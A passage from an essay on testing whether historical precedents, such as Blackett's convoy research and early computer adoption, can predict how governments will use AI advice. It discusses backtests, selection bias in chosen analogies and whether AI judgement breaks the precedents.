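Crisis deadlines are much harder to study, because there are few crises and no two are alike. Tests on past decisions have a different weakness, because a model trained after the decision could already know what happened next. The World Peace Foundation's writer, for example, asked the AI model Claude for the memo a national security adviser might have written on Iran, using only public material up to 26 February 2026. Forethought suggests making such tests fairer by using models whose training data stop at a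 strict cut-off date.

### Are the analogies chosen to fit?

A sceptic could object that people choose whichever precedent suits their conclusion. An optimist can cite Patrick Blackett's convoy research, a pessimist can cite Vietnam War body counts, and both examples would be accurate. If each of six earlier tools had an even chance of looking like a success or a failure, there would be about a 97% chance that they included at least one of each, so finding a precedent that fits a conclusion is almost no evidence for it.

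The best reply is to compare mechanisms and report where they differ. Blackett's advice worked partly because results came back within months, so the convoys are a good guide to AI advice only where results also come back that quickly. Malphurs's comparison is more credible than one that lists only similarities, because he published the passages that failed his test as well as those that passed.

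His test is still lenient. Becker's remarks about training and staffing might hold just as well with "photocopier" in place of "computer", in which case we learn little from them about AI in particular. A stricter test would try several tools, including some that turned out not to matter, and keep only the passages that fit AI better than they fit those tools. Malphurs also chose the article, and historians chose most of the cases of surprise attack because they were disasters. Forecasts guard better against this kind of selection, since nobody can choose an analogy to fit events that have not happened yet.

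A second objection is that AI may be too different for any precedent to help. M.L.R. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine that judgement becomes more important when analysis is plentiful, but he leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise judgement itself. Earlier tools almost always left the choice to a person, so the lessons about uptake assume that a leader can accept or ignore advice. If governments began to let AI make the choice, the closer precedent would be controlling distant officials. Washington could trust those officials with more authority only once it could check their work.
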